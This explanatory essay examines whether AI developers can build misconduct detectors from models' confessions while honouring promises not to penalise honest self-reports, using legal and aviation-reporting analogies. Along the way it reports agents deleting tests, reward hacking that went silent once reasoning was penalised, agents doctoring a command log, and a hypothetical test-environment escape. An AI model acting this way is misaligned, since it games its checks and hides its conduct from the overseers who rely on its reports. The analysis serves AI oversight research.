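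Some methods for removing the influence of training data require planning ahead. A developer can train separate submodels on separate parts of its data, average their outputs, and later delete any submodel whose data it may no longer use. The developer could likewise train one probe on confessions and another on independently labelled sessions, then drop the confession probe when a protected model is involved. This works only if the developer chose the other probe's layer and threshold without looking at the confession probe.

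Another method, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence. In its simplest form, including one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. For 100 examples together, the limit rises to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no guarantee. The method could therefore support a developer's promise to one agent that its confession hardly mattered, but not the same promise about 100 agents' confessions taken together.

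Mukherjee and Chang come closest to a rule that a developer could adopt for detectors. They worry that companies will train a model on copyrighted works, use its outputs to train a second model, and continue until nobody can trace the works. Under their proposal, once a court has found that the first model's training infringed copyright, any model "principally derived" from it would be presumed tainted. The later model's developer could rebut this by proving that the model has an independent, lawful history, or that the developer had removed the taint through effective unlearning or a "curative rebuild", which means retraining from scratch on verifiably clean data.

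They put the burden on the developer because only the developer has the records. *Kastigar* puts it on the government for the same reason. Their test for derivation is looser than the FTC's because it requires the later model to depend materially on the earlier one. One confession among thousands of labels would probably not meet it, but starting from the old detector's weights would. They also reject superficial cleaning of the data. Their proposal depends on a court's finding of infringement. There is no equivalent finding when a developer asks a model what it did, so the developer would have to decide that using a protected confession triggers the presumption.

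### What agreement between the old and new detectors proves

If the rebuilt detector flags nearly the same sessions as the old one, that agreement alone doesn't show whether retraining removed the taint. The detectors could agree because the misconduct is real and the confessions never mattered, or because the rebuild copied the old detector's choices. Achille and colleagues confirm that similar outputs do not by themselves mean that a cleaning has failed. A classifier that has forgotten a particular photograph of a dog should still label it a dog if a model that never saw the photograph would do the same.

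Even measuring the agreement requires care, because flags are rare. Two detectors that each flag 1% of sessions at random will agree on 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of them, mostly by leaving the same sessions alone. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random detectors have a κ of 0. If the detectors share 90% of their flags, raw agreement rises only to 99.8%, but κ rises to 0.90. Jiang and colleagues' two judges also had a κ of 0.90.

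To find out whether the misconduct is real, the developer should have someone examine the files from sessions that both detectors flagged, only one flagged, and neither flagged. If the agents deleted tests in the sessions that both flagged, the detectors are right about those sessions. This check shows how accurate the detectors are, but not whether the new one derives from the old one, since a perfect copy of an accurate detector would also be accurate.

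Shared mistakes are more informative about copying. If the old and rebuilt detectors each wrongly flagged 100 of the same 10,000 innocent sessions, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about one. Sharing 60 would point to a common cause, though perhaps a harmless one, because some innocent sessions look suspicious to any detector, such as those where an agent removes a test at the user's request. To allow for this, the developer can also compare the old detector with a third that certainly never used the confessions, such as one saved before the first confession. If the old detector shares 60 mistakes with the rebuilt one and 55 with the saved one, the confessions explain little of the overlap. If it shares 60 and 10, information from the confessions has probably leaked into the rebuilt detector.

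Honest admissions are particularly useful test cases because, in the two-axis example, only the probe trained on confessions flagged one. If a supposedly clean detector scores such sessions highly, the developer should check whether admissions have entered its training data. A low score is less conclusive, because if confessions supplied only the labels, the old detector would not have learned to respond to admissions either. Accurate file-based relabelling might also have produced the same labels. Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lay in nearly orthogonal directions, so the developer could also compare the old and new probes on models that misjudge themselves. If the old labels tracked what models believed about themselves and the new ones track conduct, the probes should differ on these models, and close agreement would be suspicious.

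The rebuilt probe can also agree with the old detector because almost any probe would find the same feature, as Anthropic's best random direction nearly did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested whether models can predict labels derived from their own activations, and for comparison it shuffled the training labels before fitting the probe. A developer can use the same control by fitting many probes to shuffled labels on the same sessions and measuring how often they agree with the old detector. If they agree almost as often as the rebuilt probe does, the rebuilt probe's agreement provides little evidence about the misconduct or about copying.

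The developer can also change the choices that the two detectors share. It can refit the new one at another layer, with a judge from another company, or on sessions from a different month. If the detectors still agree after these changes, the agreement is unlikely to come from a copied setting or one judge's tendencies. In Jiang and colleagues' work, some detectors used features of the code's structure that were also available to the judge that wrote the labels. This shared input may have made those detectors look somewhat more accurate than they would have with a judge without access to it.

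None of these checks can show where the idea of looking for deleted tests came from. Two teams could build identical detectors, one taking the category from a confession and the other from published research, and no statistical test could tell the detectors apart. Mukherjee and Chang take a similar position on copyright. They would let courts consider technical tests of a model only as support for documents showing its history, and would require the developer to register the method of any test in advance.

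## Rules a developer could adopt and the records they need

No statistical test can show where the idea for a detector came from, so a developer that promises to protect self-reports needs a written rule about their use and records showing that it followed the rule. OpenAI does not mention detectors in its promise about confessions. A developer could fill that gap by adopting any of the four rules below.

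| Rule | What the developer may do with a detector built from confessions | What it must be able to prove |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Anything, including lowering the reporter's reward | Nothing about the detector |
| Statement-only protection | Anything, if it built the detector from leads and not from the confession itself | That the confession's words and verdict stayed out of the training data |
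| Derivative protection | Act on a flag against the reporter only if the flag has an independent source | That each such flag owed nothing to the confession |
| No-penalty rule | Detect, investigate and contain misconduct by any model, without penalising the reporter | That no flag from the detector lowered the reporter's reward or led to another penalty |

A developer that sets no limit gives up no safety benefit and keeps few records. It could still honour the narrow reading of OpenAI's promise, because the coding agent would keep its full reward for the session in which it deleted the test. But if a model expected its admissions to reduce its reward in later sessions, this rule would give it the most reason to stay silent.

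### Proffer letters and leads

American prosecutors often give statement-only protection to suspects who are considering cooperation. Before the suspect talks, both sides sign a proffer letter. Terms vary between offices, but prosecutors usually agree not to present the suspect's statements in their main case at trial, while keeping the right to follow leads from them. In many letters, the stated purpose of keeping that right is to avoid a *Kastigar* hearing, at which prosecutors would have to prove that their evidence had independent sources. Letters also commonly let prosecutors quote the statements against a defendant who later testifies differently. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced an agreement allowing this in *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995).

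Under the same terms, an engineer could read the coding agent's confession, open the session log, compare the test files and label the session from that comparison, but could not use the confession's text as a training example. Copying the confession's verdict into the label is harder to classify. The label would then be the agent's own statement recorded as a 1, so a developer that takes the rule seriously should treat copying the verdict as using the statement. New categories and choices of logs suggested by the confession would count as leads. If the agent later told a user that it had repaired the fault, the developer could quote the confession to correct that claim.

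For deleted tests, this rule requires little more than checking files. It is much harder to follow for a hidden goal that nobody planted, because the confession may be the only available label. The rule also does little to reduce a model's risk of being caught later, because a detector built from verified leads may flag it as often as one built from copied labels.

### Derivative protection

Derivative protection gives the developer the same burden of proof the government bears under *Kastigar*. Before acting on a flag against the coding agent, the developer would have to show that the flag came from an independent source, such as a detector frozen before the confession or a clean rebuild it would have done anyway. Of the four rules, this one does the most to prevent a model from being caught because it was honest.

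It can also leave more harmful acts undetected. Suppose agents delete tests 1,000 times a month. A detector trained on confessions catches 900 of the deletions, and a clean detector catches 750 of the same 900. If the developer uses only the clean detector, it misses another 150 deletions a month. If the only measure is how many deletions the developer learns about, the promise is worthwhile only if it leads models to confess to more than 150 additional deletions a month that the clean detector misses.

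A strict version would have worse consequences in an emergency. If only the tainted detector flagged an agent breaking out of its test environment, the developer could not use that flag to stop it. Few developers would keep such a promise, and breaking it could do more damage than never making it. Discussing its own draft policy, Forethought warns that a company that broke a commitment would set a damaging precedent in the area where it wants to build trust.

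### The aviation rule and a ban on penalties

Aviation regulators also depend on people to report mistakes that nobody else saw. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and uses the reports to warn of hazards. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using these reports, or "information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The ban does not cover information about accidents or criminal offences, which the reporting programme excludes.

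The FAA can still bring a case if it learns of the violation in another way. Under a separate policy, it then generally waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It still records the new violation. Pilots are protected from enforcement based on evidence derived from their reports, but safety staff can still act on what they learn.

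A no-penalty rule would similarly separate safety work from punishment. When the detector flags the coding agent, the developer could stop the session, inspect the files and make the tests read-only so that no agent can delete them again. Google already uses flags for such repairs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying that signals from its monitors help it harden its systems and that it avoids using monitor outputs as a training signal.

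Some of the aviation programme's conditions would suit AI models poorly. Requiring the violation to be inadvertent would exclude the deliberate cheating that models confess to most reliably. The exception for accidents does little harm in aviation, because investigators will examine the wreckage with or without a report, but a model's most serious misconduct may leave no comparable evidence. Removing identifying details would also protect a model less than a pilot, because the detector will flag the same conduct in any copy of the model, whichever session the confession came from.

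The regulation also binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot over the same event. A developer would likewise need to specify whether its rule binds customers who run the model and the detector themselves.

The developer would also have to define "penalty". A lower reward clearly counts. But flags can also lead OpenAI to pause a training run, and a model that cared about its own future might mind a cancelled run more than a lost reward. A no-penalty rule that allows containment has to allow pauses, so the developer should state that in the promise.

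*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes another borderline case, a method called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack during training, GRAFT confines what the model learns from that episode to a designated set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, removing these parameters could prevent even hacks that the monitors had missed. The developer does not have to lower a reward, but it still uses the monitor's flag to erase a habit. GRAFT is allowed if the promise covers only rewards, but if the promise says that nothing in a confession will be "held against" the model, a model that wanted to keep the habit could fairly object.

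Under a no-penalty rule, a developer gives up the benefit of penalising conduct that the confession-trained detector catches. That benefit can be large. Jiang and colleagues used penalties to cut cheating from most passing solutions to a few per cent, but they trained their detector on labels other than confessions. A developer could do the same, penalising conduct only when a detector built from file checks flags it and using the confession-trained detector only for monitoring.

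Compliance with this rule is also easier to prove than compliance with derivative protection. Derivative protection requires the developer to show that a flag had an independent source, which means tracing it back through the detector's labels, examples and design. Under this rule, the developer has to show that it imposed no penalty. It can do that by tracing the flag forward to the systems that received it, which can log what they receive.

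### Whether a promise changes what models report

Both derivative protection and the no-penalty rule rest on the idea that models will report less if their reports lead to penalties later. Let *a* be the average reward for an honest confession and *b* the average reward for a false denial. Let *n* be the average number of extra flags that a habit of confessing brings the model in later sessions, *L* the reward it loses for each flag, and *δ* the weight it gives to those sessions, between 0 and 1. Honesty then pays if:

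*a* − *b* > *δnL*

With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5, *n* = 0.6 and *L* = 1, honesty is the better strategy unless *δ* is more than two thirds. Derivative protection aims to reduce *n* to 0, where *n* counts only flags that the developer acts on, and the no-penalty rule sets *L* to 0. But ordinary reinforcement learning does not link a confession to penalties in later episodes, so *δ* is close to 0 and neither promise makes a difference.

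The clearest evidence about penalties comes from a case in which *δ* did not matter, because the penalty fell in the same episode. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

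If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and those the model mentioned falling from about 89 to 80. Most of the change would be additional silent cheating. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly found that penalties for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

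A detector that mistakes honest admissions for misconduct, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe sometimes did, could also discourage candour. If a developer deducted reward for the detector's flags, an agent could lose reward for telling a user that it had skipped a step. Training would then discourage such admissions directly, even if the model knew nothing about how the developer built the detector.

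There is less evidence that models look ahead to later training, as they would if *δ* were above 0. OpenAI has described models that reason explicitly about their grades, and warns that a model might behave well only when it believes someone is monitoring it. But in one of OpenAI's examples, the model reasons that it cares only about its grade for the current conversation, which suggests a *δ* close to 0.

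The best current confessions are a product of training, which is another reason to doubt the incentive argument. OpenAI trained a model against a weak grader that the model could exploit in both its main answers and its confessions. As training went on, the true quality of the answers fell, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI kept the rewards for answers and confessions separate throughout the run, so the improvement came from rewarding confessions and not from any change in the promise. Measuring the effect of a promise would require telling models different things about how OpenAI would use their confessions, and its announcement describes no such experiment.

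In *Making deals with AIs*, researchers offered to compensate any model that reported being misaligned, from a total pool of $100. *xodarap's shortform* reports that in a later round only Gemini 2.5 Flash said it was misaligned. It asked for its reward to go to MIRI, an AI safety research institute. Two Grok models replied that they did not believe they were misaligned and that a false claim would go against their design. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, were misaligned, so the result is weak evidence about whether a credible promise of compensation would lead a misaligned model to admit it.

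Economic theory suggests that leniency has limits even for agents that understand the rules perfectly. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how hard to try to hide it. Stricter auditing deters some violations, but agents that still break the rule hide it better, so the chance of catching them can fall. Similarly, if a detector becomes good at finding deleted tests, agents that still cheat could switch to methods that are harder to detect.

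Gans and Holden also find that leniency after a breach cannot always achieve both deterrence and disclosure, because the two may require different fines. OpenAI's confession method has this difficulty, since an agent that keeps full marks after confessing loses nothing by cheating. Gans and Holden's model suggests another way to deter cheating. On a task with no legitimate solution, cheating is never worse for an agent than giving up if it earns nothing for stopping and can lose only that task's reward. If a developer gave the coding agent some credit for reporting that it could not fix the program, the agent would gain less by deleting the test, and the developer would not have to rely on a confession afterwards.

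### What developers have promised so far

No AI developer appears to have adopted a policy on detectors derived from self-reports, but the leading companies have described practices that keep some monitoring results out of training. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI began leaving rewards unchanged after a flag because it had seen agents continue to exploit rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic says it does not train its models against its monitor for reward hacking in training data.

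These practices resemble a no-penalty rule, but the companies adopted them to keep their monitors useful and do not present them as promises to a model. A company could change them without breaking a promise to anyone. They also cover particular monitors, so they might not apply to a detector built for another purpose.

Proposals for promises to AI systems are broader but don't specifically address detectors. Lukas Finnveden suggests that companies avoid deceiving AI systems about deals, reserve a string of text for statements that are always honest, and compensate AI systems that suffer harm by helping them. Forethought's draft develops these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA, which would mark its most important statements with "honesty tags" and commit not to lie between them, with two exceptions: pretraining data could contain false statements inside the tags, and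 the company could test some models with false tagged statements after training them to expect this.

Under the draft, MAGMA would also make sure that its models know about the policy. It would not make deceptive offers of cooperation to any model version that did not know about it, except in some stress tests. MAGMA "intends" to compensate models for harms they suffer while helping it, but makes no firm commitment. It would keep the weights of deployed models, along with the prompts and context of experiments that deceived them, so that it could compensate the models later.

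A developer could use honesty tags to tell a model which rule applies to its confession, but the tagged statement would have to be literally true. The promise "Nothing you say will be held against you" would be hard to keep if the developer trained detectors on the confession. An auditor could check a narrower promise, such as "We will not lower your reward because of a detector trained on this confession."

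Under the draft, MAGMA would not filter examples of its own policy violations out of pretraining data, so later models could learn whether the company had kept its promises about earlier confessions. This is the most plausible way for a promise to influence reporting, since a model that has read how the company treated earlier reporters may expect the same treatment. A developer that exploits confessions now could therefore damage its credibility with future models, even if current models ignore it.

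*Model Amnesty Project*, a proposal on an online forum, goes much further by offering amnesty to a self-directed AI that agrees to obey the law and cooperate. It deals with the AI's continued existence, so it does not settle what a developer may do with information from a confession.

### The records each rule needs

With no limit, a developer needs no special records, provided it does not promise more. The other rules need different ones.

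| Record | Statement-only protection | Derivative protection | No-penalty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of every training row | The source of the text and of the label | The same, plus any prompt that generated the row and the reason for selecting it | Enough to identify every detector built from confessions |
| Design decisions, with dates | Only the rule for what counts as a lead | Categories, layer, threshold, test set and the reason for each rebuild | The definition of a penalty, and any changes to it |
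| Who saw the report | The people and models that assigned labels | Everyone who chose data, wrote instructions or designed the detector, including judge models | The people who can change rewards |
| Where each flag went | Not needed | Every flag used against the reporter | Every flag, including copies sent to other systems |

A developer can easily record a row's origin when creating the row, but often can't reconstruct it later. In the coding agent's case, the developer might record that the session entered the training set through a random sample on 3 May, that a judge model labelled it from the files, and that the judge's instructions contained no confession. For a synthetic session, the developer would record which prompt was used and where its example came from. Dates matter for the same reason they did in *Otunyo*, where the FBI could show that it had cracked the passcode before the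 suspect disclosed it.

The developer should also save each version of the detector with its training data, settings and random seeds, because it needs these to repeat the training with the confessions left out. For a linear probe, this takes very little storage.

Records help only if the monitored agents cannot change them. Gans and Holden recount that some of the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident developed ways to make a command log appear to show different actions. A developer that uses AI agents to assemble its training data should therefore keep the records of where the data came from in a system where those agents can add entries but not edit or delete them.

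A developer can also break a no-penalty rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic meant to keep its oversight away from Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought, or written reasoning, but accidentally trained against it in about 8% of training episodes. It describes this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. A developer could similarly connect a confession-trained detector to a reward by mistake.

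Random checks can find a mistake of that size. If 8% of episodes are affected, an auditor who examines 50 at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Rarer problems are harder to detect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a similar accident at OpenAI, where the affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. In its hypothetical example, a model mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of episodes and learns from the accident to stop mentioning them, but OpenAI's overall measure of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning stays the same.

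In that scenario, only 0.0015% of episodes contain both the faulty grader and a mention of the goals, so an auditor would need to read about 200,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor would need to read only about 200 to have the same chance of finding an episode that used the faulty grader. Auditors of a no-penalty rule should therefore check which inputs each reward used instead of waiting for the confession rate to drop.

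### Who reviews disputes

A pilot can contest an FAA penalty, but a model usually does not know that a detector has flagged it or what the detector was trained on. If reviews happened only when the model complained, they would rarely happen. The developer could instead have a reviewer examine every proposed penalty that relies on a detector whose training history includes confessions, plus a random sample of other penalties.

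Existing bodies could take on part of this work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But their job is to judge risk, and they might be reluctant to rule out a useful flag because of a promise to a model. The Honesty Policy Compliance Officer in Forethought's draft is a closer equivalent. This officer would check the logged uses of honesty tags every quarter and publish a report on whether the company followed the policy. The draft also protects employees who report violations.

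The reviewer should not report to the team that built the detector, and needs direct access to the training records. Justice Marshall worried about proof by mere assertion, and a developer can address that worry by deciding in advance what happens when a record is missing. Under derivative protection, the reviewer would then treat the flag as derived from the confession. Under a no-penalty rule, the reviewer would cancel any penalty whose inputs the developer cannot identify, but leave containment measures in place.
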